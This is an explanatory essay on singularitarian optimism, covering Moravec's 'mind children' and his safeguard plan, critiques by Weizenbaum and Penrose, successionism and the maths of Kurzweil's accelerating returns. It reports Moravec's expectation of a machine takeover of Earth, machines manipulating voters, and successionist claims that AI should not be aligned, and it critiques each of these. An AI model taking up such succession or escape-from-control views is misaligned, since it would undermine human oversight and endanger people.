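# Singularitarian optimism about benevolent superintelligence and human–machine merger

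## What did singularitarians believe, and what do their terms mean?

Singularitarian optimism is a family of views about what will happen when machines become more intelligent than people. Its best-known advocates are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who took up forecasting in the 1980s. Both expected such machines within decades and welcomed them. Moravec saw them as humanity's children and heirs. Kurzweil expected people to merge their minds with the machines until nobody could tell where the person ended and the machine began. In the 1990s these ideas circulated mostly among enthusiasts on internet mailing lists. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought them to a wide audience. Some of the first self-described singularitarians later became prominent for warning about such machines.

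### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which applies the word to any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and the definition leaves open whether it would be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things no single person can, but they can't hold a real-time conversation as a person can.

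In a FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) also distinguished weak from strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human mind running faster than a brain, for example a thousand times faster. Strong superintelligence is qualitatively smarter than a human mind. Speeding up a dog's brain would never produce a human intellect, and there may be kinds of intelligence that speeding up a human brain would never produce either.

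I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Kurzweil left out that condition when he quoted the passage forty years later.

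In *Singularitarian FAQ*, which early singularitarians wrote for newcomers, Worley gave a simplified example of the self-improvement loop. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then needs only half the time to design the next. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds two, so in theory the AI could complete any number of doublings within two years, which is what Worley meant by technology progressing "infinitely fast".

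"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, traced its use for human history to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the modern use of the term. In an interview reprinted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and writing a short piece about it for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He argued that once machines reach the human level, people will no longer drive creative progress and cannot know where it will lead.

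Kurzweil emphasized speed, defining the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He derived it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In his version, growth rates stay finite but look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

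In a letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that the rushing pace of change was "not the historical meaning" of the word "singularity". He preferred to define the singularity by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Most of these writers could accept defining the term as a predicted period of technological change that is driven by greater-than-human intelligence and is too fast for unaided humans to follow.

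### Transhumanism and the ways of changing a person

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. A transhumanist need not expect a singularity. The philosopher Max More gave the word this sense in 1990, and a glossary he posted to the Extropian mailing list (More 2001) applies it to philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Bostrom's FAQ defines it more practically, by the goals of eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. It also insists on choice, since some people will prefer to stay as they are and transhumanists want a world that respects that. These people are the "unenhanced humans" of the later debate.

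Augmentation means using devices, drugs or genetic changes to improve a living person's mental abilities. The most important device here is the brain–computer interface (BCI), which reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. The cochlear implant, which sends sound signals to a deaf person's auditory nerve, is a familiar medical device related to BCIs.

Uploading, a more drastic step, means recreating a particular person's mind as software by copying the structure and activity of the brain. In Bostrom's account, a scanner would first map the connections among roughly 100 billion neurons and record the strength of each. Neuroscientists would have to supply working models of every type of neuron, and a powerful computer would then run the complete simulation. He also described a gradual route, in which implants or a simulation take over from the neurons one at a time.

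"Merger" is the general term for joining human and machine thinking so closely that no clear line remains between them. Kurzweil expected this to happen mainly through devices inside the brain, though uploading would also achieve it.

Alignment, a newer term, means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. Around 2000, the nearest equivalent was "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed to remain benevolent as it improves itself.

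### The lists, and the word "singularitarian"

Much of this vocabulary developed among the Extropians, a transhumanist group around More and his Extropy Institute. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, called their philosophy a specific "brand" of transhumanism, built on increasing "extropy", meaning a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The tone was libertarian and cheerful. More's glossary includes "neg", for a person who complains, and "disasterbation", for idle fantasies about catastrophe. The World Transhumanist Association, a democratic membership body, was broader and more academic. The movement's centre later shifted to Silicon Valley, where the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, were both based.

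It was a small world. Moravec and More were both among the expert readers whom Kurzweil thanked for reviewing *The Singularity Is Near*.

The *Lexicon of Terms*, a later and longer transhumanist glossary, credits the word "singularitarian" to Mark Plus, a prolific coiner of Extropian words, in 1991. It says he used the word for a person who "believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky quoted the older definition differently, as a person who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. Under either definition, a person only had to hold an opinion to count as a singularitarian. The word did not catch on quickly, and at the end of 2001 More still had it on his list of obvious terms to add.

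By then Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was barely twenty, had taken over the word. According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he wanted to build a movement, asked Plus for ownership of the word, and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky also graded this work, counting helping when a chance comes along as 25 per cent, looking for chances as 50, and planning and creating them as 80. According to Worley's FAQ, a person can therefore expect the singularity and still not be a singularitarian.

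Yudkowsky's definition of a singularitarian included two further conditions. A singularitarian had to see the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, which excluded anyone waiting for a religious apocalypse. They also had to want it to be for everyone, so someone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

The definition of a singularitarian did not include a belief that superintelligence would be benevolent. Yudkowsky hoped for what he called Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being, but he allowed that a singularitarian might expect the singularity to exterminate humanity "and go on to better things", provided she accepted that it would exterminate her too.

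Members of the movement were still debating its name in September 2000, when one asked for a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians" and another jokingly proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) told the second member to wash out his mouth with soap, saying that the movement was not a cult and that he himself had no authority over anybody.

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil broadened the word again, applying it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. The term no longer required activism or approval. Kurzweil described the coming period as "neither utopian nor dystopian", though he titled a later chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and made his own approval clear. Writers have since broadened the word further, some to include anyone who predicts a singularity. Transpolitica's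 *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose author prints "singularitarian" on his business card, uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence, AI without the narrow range of today's systems. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "elder Singularitarians".

For the optimists, the useful definition of a singularitarian is someone who expects the singularity and thinks it can and should go well. This definition falls between Yudkowsky's and Kurzweil's.

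### The optimistic case in five claims

Why should it go well? The optimists gave several answers and often ran them together. Taken apart, their case comes to five claims.

1. **Machine intelligence will soon exceed human intelligence.** The standard argument starts from hardware. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. Moravec, extrapolating from the retina, had arrived at 10¹⁴. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom argued that researchers could find the software by studying how brains learn, and set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century. Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation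 by the end of the 2020s.

2. **The machines will descend from humanity and carry on its civilization.** In his 1999 book *Robot*, which Kurzweil quotes, Moravec called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs" and "children of our minds". Kurzweil wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", since they will come out of human civilization and derive from biological designs.

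3. **People will merge with the machines.** Kurzweil's favoured means is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell. Billions of them would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with the neurons there. In a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity*, contrasted this with "one thin pipe" between brain and computer: the machine intelligence would sit in billions of places at once. The biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity, while he expected the machine part to double in power at least every year, so the machine part would end up doing most of the thinking.

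4. **Merger removes the conflict between humans and AI.** A conflict needs two sides. After the singularity, Kurzweil wrote, there will be no distinction between human and machine, and when a character in one of his imaginary dialogues asks about machine knowledge as opposed to human knowledge, a machine from 2048 answers that "we like to think of it as one civilization". He knew that some people would refuse to merge and would still want to stay on top. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, told them that the superhuman intelligences would appear to them as "transcendent servants", and that looking after them would take up only a trivial part of the new intellectual power.

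5. **AI built into human society takes on its values.** Kurzweil described present-day society as "already a human-machine civilization" and expected the intelligence that grows out of it to go on representing that civilization. He also expected it to have great respect for its biological heritage.

The fourth claim depends on the third, but a person can otherwise accept some of the claims and reject others. Moravec emphasizes descent. If the machines are humanity's children, their future is a human success even if no living person joins them in it. This is a form of the successor view, which holds that machines that replace humanity could be its rightful heirs whether or not people merge with them. Moravec did say that the heirs would "share our goals and values", which brings him close to the fifth claim, but machines could be humanity's descendants without sharing its values, just as ordinary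 children can differ from their parents. Kurzweil emphasizes merger, the peace he expects to follow from it, and the human character of a civilization with machines throughout it.

Others accepted fewer of the five. In 2000, Yudkowsky was sure that greater-than-human intelligence was coming, barring disaster, and wanted it as soon as possible. But he did not assume it would be benevolent. He could imagine superintelligences that had no particular reason to be fond of humanity and would break people up "into spare atoms". Bostrom's FAQ reports that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves, by uploading or by gradual augmentation. But it says the "paramount question" is what anyone can do to make superintelligence benefit people rather than harm them.

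## Why did Hans Moravec welcome machines as humanity's heirs?

Moravec's case for welcoming machines as heirs starts with what people inherit. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that human genes hold about a billion bits of information, which blind selection took some three billion years to produce. Learning is faster, because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and printing and computers let knowledge accumulate outside human brains.

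People inherit both genes and culture, and machines hold a growing share of the culture. Moravec expected machines to become able to maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next with no human in between. He called this a "genetic takeover" and wrote that DNA would "find itself out of a job".

Moravec thought of humanity as minds and culture, whereas anyone who thinks of it as a biological species would see its replacement by machines as extinction. He noted that a person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, while much of what the person learned is lost at death, and he wanted to save that learning. He openly acknowledged what would be lost in turn. *Mind Children* describes a world in which cultural change has "swept away" the human race. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright,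 2026) quotes a passage from a year before the book, in which he announced "This is the end" and hoped people would take pride when machines called themselves our descendants.

In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, Moravec also says that sooner or later a catastrophe will come that biological humans can survive only by radically changing what they are. He thought nobody could stop the process, and described people like him as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He was also bored, and asked, "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?"

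### How much computing a mind needs

Moravec was unusual among AI researchers of his day in treating computing power as the main obstacle. By the 1960s, programs could prove theorems and play good checkers, but robots with cameras took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this gap to evolution. Animals had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people do it badly. He therefore based his estimate of the computing power needed on perception. He chose the retina, the best understood large piece of the nervous system, because robot vision programs already did a similar job.

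Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, worked in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections of edges or motion per second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. 10 million × 100 is a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. 1,000 × 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

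The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the shakiest. *The Age of Robots* (1993) and *After Life* both put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. *After Life* explains that the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but fills 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are small. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise, but by 1998 he was scaling by size alone.

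A tenfold underestimate of the computing required would delay the date by less than seven years if a dollar buys a thousand times more computing every twenty years, as Moravec reckoned it had for most of the century.

He tried to check the result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his figure.

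Moravec's estimate also depends on efficient software. He allowed only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that programs could instead reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom, who counted signals at synapses, got a figure a thousand times higher.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec used this target to set a timetable for "universal robots", general-purpose machines that run different programs for different jobs. The dates and the first column of computing power below come from *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994). The second column comes from his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, in which he kept 2010 for the first generation and 2040 for human-level machines.

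| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Moving about and handling objects under fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million | Human | Reasoning about the simulation |

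*The Age of Robots* had given the fourth generation only 3 million MIPS, with the same dates.

A first-generation robot would have "the personality of a washing machine". If it failed at a task in a cramped kitchen, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or buy another program. A second-generation robot would try alternatives, and small programs called conditioning modules would make it more likely to repeat the successful ones. Its owner could train it by saying "good!" or "bad!". A third-generation robot would make most of its mistakes in simulation, and could learn a job by watching someone do it. The fourth generation would add reasoning programs that the rest of the AI industry had meanwhile perfected. If someone told such a robot that the bath was running, it would work out that the tub would overflow and go to turn off the tap. It could also accept a goal as broad as "earn a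 living" or "make a smarter robot", and from then on robots would design their own successors.

In Moravec's design, powerful reasoning produces the plans, but much simpler conditioning modules determine which outcomes the machine pursues. He intended to use those modules to control the machines' behavior.

### A pension for the whole species

For the first century or so, Moravec's plan included taxes, elections and many laws. It was much more cautious than the slogan "mind children" implies, since the slogan suggests that parents step aside.

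Moravec argued that once robots do all the farming and manufacturing, people can earn money only by serving one another. Since robots don't buy these services, money flows to the factory owners and does not come back. He expected the majority to vote for a remedy. In the United States, the government could tax the robot companies, pay the money out through social security, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. "So, we will retire the entire human race", he told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He thought people would take to this life, since hunter-gatherers in good country had worked only now and then.

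Moravec predicted that by about 2050, companies would have no human staff. They could own property and make contracts, as companies do now, but they could not vote. He called the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain" and thought voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because he thought engineers could build robots that enjoy serving, whereas people inherit other desires and have to be enslaved by force.

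Moravec wanted to build safeguards into the machines' motives. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming people. Moravec wanted a far longer version in the conditioning modules of every company, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations", so there would be a period of tuning. If an accident or a malicious person produced a rogue company, police clauses would make the law-abiding companies act together to cut it off or use force against it. Anti-trust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers a company could sell to a human customer.

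That last rule was needed because a person who turned into a robot would have a machine's power without the laws built into machines. Moravec would therefore let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan only "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough for a home in space. He thought voters might let a person hedge by leaving behind a copy whose mind had been altered to prefer staying.

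Moravec did much to popularize the idea of moving a mind into a machine, but he wanted to banish everyone who moved theirs. His scheme treated merger as a danger to peace on Earth, whereas Kurzweil expected merger to bring peace.

### The Exes

Moravec called the emigrants "Exes". Some would be former humans, and others would be former companies. The companies would start as research divisions that firms had set up on asteroids, where energy was cheap and taxes were low, and would be left on their own when their parent firms failed. Both kinds of Exes would redesign themselves freely and swap designs until it no longer mattered much which had started out as people.

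Moravec expected the Exes to form an ecology, with territories, parasites and occasional fights, though he thought clever beings would settle most disputes by compromise or by merging. If an Ex fell behind, its neighbors would probably eat it and reuse its matter, energy and useful thoughts. The same might routinely happen to humans "who dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving.

Moravec thought Exes would stay decent partly because each would divide its mind in two. A detailed design would change all the time, while a constitution of basic principles would change rarely, because even a superintelligence cannot foresee what follows from altering its own foundations. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law in their constitutions, and former humans would keep ordinary human decency. Reputation would reinforce this decency. People can keep track of about two hundred relationships,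 but Exes could remember billions of individuals, so a known cheat would find no partners. Over long periods, selection would spread the constitutions that served their owners well.

### Would the safeguards last?

The laws inside the companies are sound only as long as people can revise them, and Moravec gave a reason to doubt that people could. He wrote in 1993 that companies would compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and would steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the law, so a company could profit from steering them without breaking any rule. The 1994 essay is otherwise close to the earlier one but omits this passage.

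The police clauses work well against a single rogue, but if the law contains a mistake, every company that runs on it shares the mistake, and so do the police. Platt objected that these clauses were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, and that the system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it."

The laws would have no voters behind them in space, and Moravec wrote that they would "diminish in significance" there as former companies altered themselves without human direction. He also expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy. Together, these predictions leave Earth defended by slower, law-bound machines against faster ones that have outgrown the law. He did suggest widening the police clauses into a planetary defense, but he gave no reason to think the defenders would keep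 up. He told Platt that once the machines in space wanted the planet, "I don't think humanity will last long". He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

Reputation doesn't protect a slow neighbor if eating the slow is routine. Suppose trade with a neighbor brings an Ex a gain *g* each year, and the Ex values each year's gain at a fraction *d* of the year before. Trading forever is then worth *g* + *gd* + *gd*² + …, or *g*/(1 − *d*). If the Ex eats the neighbor, it gets the neighbor's matter and energy, *M*, at once, but loses *L* by frightening off other partners. The neighbor is safe while *g*/(1 − *d*) is larger than *M* − *L*, which may well be true between equals. A slow neighbor has almost nothing to trade, so *g* is close to zero and only *L* protects it. But if eating the slow is routine, nobody loses a reputation by doing it, so *L* is close to zero as well. Moravec's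 two expectations are therefore consistent only if reputation protects the strong.

Selection among constitutions has the same defect, since it favors whatever spreads. Penrose made this point in his review of *Mind Children*. He wrote that natural selection among living things had operated for billions of years, and he found it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could trust a similar process among programs.

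Moravec's fallback was that the machines would feel affection for humans, or at least be curious about them, as people are about the origins of life. Preserving humans would also take very few resources. But his idea of preservation was odd. In the book excerpt printed with Blair's interview, an expanding sphere of thinking matter records everything it consumes, so that whole living worlds continue as simulations, unaware of the change. If a simulation of a person is not that person, this would preserve only copies of people.

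In a 2026 interview, Moravec, aged 77, conceded a further problem with his plan. According to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, he judged AI to be broadly on his schedule but admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people had programmed for particular functions, whereas today's neural networks develop their abilities from data. In his view, this means people can't bind such machines. This is a large concession, because everything else in his 1990s plan depended on a separate module holding the body of corporate law. Developers can still shape a network's behavior by training it, but they can't read its motives as they could read a list of rules.

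None of this changed Moravec's mind about welcoming the machines. The safeguards were meant to give living people a comfortable retirement. He thought the long run would be good because the machines were a "continuation of us", and humanity's end would be no more an extinction than the passing of any older generation. His sharpest critics attacked that belief.

### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, and then became a leading critic of AI. He said that Moravec's *Mind Children* aimed at a "final solution to the question of humanity". He explained the phrase in a 1998 conversation, published in English in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen, 2023). He didn't think Moravec was a Nazi, but he thought Moravec and the Nazis shared a contempt for human beings as they are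 and a dream of a perfect new man, at the end of which "man is no longer there". The Nazis called Jews vermin before they murdered them, and Weizenbaum feared that calling people information-processing machines would likewise make their disappearance seem bearable.

The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one respect. People who call others vermin deny them any worth, whereas Moravec saw great worth in human minds, wanted to save them from death, and proposed to support every living person in comfort. But Weizenbaum was right that Moravec's argument depends on how he describes people. Replacement can look like survival only because Moravec takes a person to be essentially information.

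Weizenbaum also refused to argue about what was technically possible. He guessed that such machines, if they ever came, were many generations away. That guess now looks wrong, but his argument didn't depend on it. He said that human dignity should not be measured by what a machine can or cannot do.

Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, attacked the theory of mind. Reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in 1990, he complained that Moravec treated a disputed assumption as settled, and set out three positions:

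- Thinking is computation, and any machine that runs the right computation is conscious.
- A computer could imitate everything a brain does, but would not be conscious. Penrose credited this view to the philosopher John Searle.
- The brain does something that no computer can imitate, so computers will never truly understand anything. This was Penrose's own view.

Moravec answered the third position in *Rise of the Robots*. If computers lack some essential ingredient, he wrote, researchers will one day find particular skills that machines can't master even with as much computing power as a brain. That is a fair test, and the results so far support Moravec more than Penrose. In 2026, Moravec said that neural networks could pass as human in conversation sooner than he had expected.

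The second position is much harder for Moravec to answer, because no skill a machine acquires could refute it. Penrose wrote that if it is true, machines could take over just as Moravec predicts, and consciousness on Earth would have given way to "insentient robots". When Platt raised this with Moravec, he asked how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it acted conscious and claimed to be. Perhaps nobody could, but then nobody could prove that it was conscious either, which matters because Moravec was proposing to leave the whole future to such robots.

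Moravec's later theory of consciousness further weakens his case for machines as heirs. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of Moravec's book *Robot*, Holt (1998) raised the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that, with a suitable interpretation, one can read any program into the changing states of a waterfall. If running a program is enough for a mind, the waterfall has one. Moravec accepted this and granted that even a rock can count as conscious. Holt then asked why anybody should bother turning the universe into mind if it already is mind. Because the theory allows rocks to be conscious, it gives no reason to prefer robots to rocks as heirs.

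### From Larry Page to the "worthy successor"

The successor view became widely known through a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. *The control key* (2023) and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as reported in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, place it at his 2013 party. In the first account, Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over the digital life of the future. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

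"Speciesism" is a term from the debate about animals for giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge applies only if machines have interests, which makes Penrose's second position relevant again. Even if they do, people aren't obliged to make way for their equals. In an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander imagined an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens may well have their own art and philosophy, but people would still be entitled to fight back.

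Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, argues that succession is inevitable. He laid out the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single authority that could decide what happens, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. He said people can still choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

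The best reply is that the four steps support only a forecast. They would hold equally well if the winners were cruel or felt nothing, and nobody has reason to be proud of such winners. The first step also depends on politics. Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit a weapon without any authority above them, so the lack of a world government doesn't prove that nobody can slow down or set conditions.

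Dan Faggella, an American writer on AI, goes further and makes succession a duty. He calls the right kind of machine a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in passing in both his essays of the 1990s. Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view and now rejects it, summarizes the claim in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as saying that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

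Even if that duty to create successors exists, it doesn't follow that humans should step aside. Moravec reserved Earth for people who wanted to stay human and gave the rest of space to their successors, which leaves the successors nearly everything. If they couldn't tolerate even that, it would count against their worthiness. The argument also depends heavily on the successors being worthy, but nobody yet knows how to test a machine for the qualities that would make it worthy, and a mistake could not be undone.

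Today's advocates of machine succession have reversed part of Moravec's position. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from the news site Vox, according to which successionists think it wrong to suppress the machines, or even to align them with human values. Moravec would have built obedience into them and denied them the vote for as long as he could. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, adds that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by separate machines but still want transformed humans to replace the biological species. Moravec accepted both kinds of successor, because the difference between them gradually disappears among his Exes.

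In the 2026 interview, Moravec still regarded machines replacing humans as a natural change of generations and saw nothing evil in it. But he acknowledged that it might end in a conflict like the one between Oedipus and his father.

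## What is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and does its argument hold?

Moravec based his dates on the falling price of computing. Kurzweil used the same trend and also tried to explain it, in his 2001 essay and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near*. If his explanation is right, computing gets cheaper for a reason that applies to technology as a whole. The trend should then outlast any particular kind of chip, and a forecaster can extend it to the singularity.

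### Feedback, S-curves and 49 machines

Kurzweil used computer design as one example of how a stage of progress supplies the tools for the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design. Kurzweil concluded that the speed, cheapness and general power of any evolutionary process grow exponentially, meaning that they multiply by the same factor over equal periods. He treated life and technology as one continuous process. The first cells took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web a few years.

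Kurzweil knew that no single technology grows like this for long. He calls a method of doing something a paradigm, and says each paradigm follows an S-curve: slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off as the method reaches its limits. He claims that the levelling off creates pressure for a replacement. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, gives the example of vacuum tubes. Around 1960 engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep a vacuum inside them, but by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. A new S-curve began where the old one flattened, and the long-run exponential is made up of these successive S-curves.

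His main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought at constant prices. The machines belong to five paradigms:

1. Electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 US census
2. Relays
3. Vacuum tubes
4. Transistors
5. Integrated circuits

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms, integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

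Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's data on computing price-performance curved upwards, meaning the growth rate itself was rising. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. It had taken ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and when he wrote, the industry was adding that much every day.

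This chart is the best part of his case because price-performance is measurable and kept growing through four changes of method. But one good data series does not establish a law of all technology. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil saw the same curve everywhere, including in economic output, brain imaging and the number of cell phones.

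### The model

The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to *V*, because they use computers to design computers. Together these assumptions give

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*

The solution is ordinary exponential growth, *W* = *W*₀ exp(*kt*), where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

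To get the upward bend, he added money. If spending on computation grows as exp(*gt*), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, then

d*W*/d*t* = *k* exp(*gt*) *W*

Dividing by *W* gives a growth rate of *k* exp(*gt*), which is itself growing exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time *t* gives

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential. The formula Kurzweil printed as his solution instead simplifies to the exponential of a constant times *t*², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The error doesn't affect his chart, because the curve he fitted to the machines is a true double exponential.

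The fitted curve also lets us test the model, and the model does badly. On that curve, price-performance doubles every four years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000, so its growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending, so spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or 1.2 per cent a year. It actually rose far more, as computing grew from tabulating machines and desk calculators into one of the world's major industries. Extra spending therefore produced far less extra growth than the model assumes.

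### Diminishing returns

Kurzweil called the first assumption, that power is proportional to knowledge, a conservative one, since independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But the shape of the curve depends entirely on it. Suppose instead that

d*W*/d*t* = *kWᵖ*

Each advance makes the next proportional advance harder if *p* is below 1 and easier if *p* is above 1. In the table, *W* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

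| *p* | Solution | After 9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 | exp(0.1*t*) | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | 10 | None: *W* becomes infinite in year 10 |

All three rows have positive feedback, because more knowledge produces new knowledge faster, but only the middle row is exponential. So Kurzweil's argument from feedback can't establish exponential growth by itself. He also needs *p* to be 1 or very close to it, which has to be measured.

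Growing effort makes *W* grow faster, but it doesn't restore the double exponential. If effort grows as exp(*gt*) and *p* is below 1, the growth rate of *W* approaches the constant *g*/(1 − *p*).

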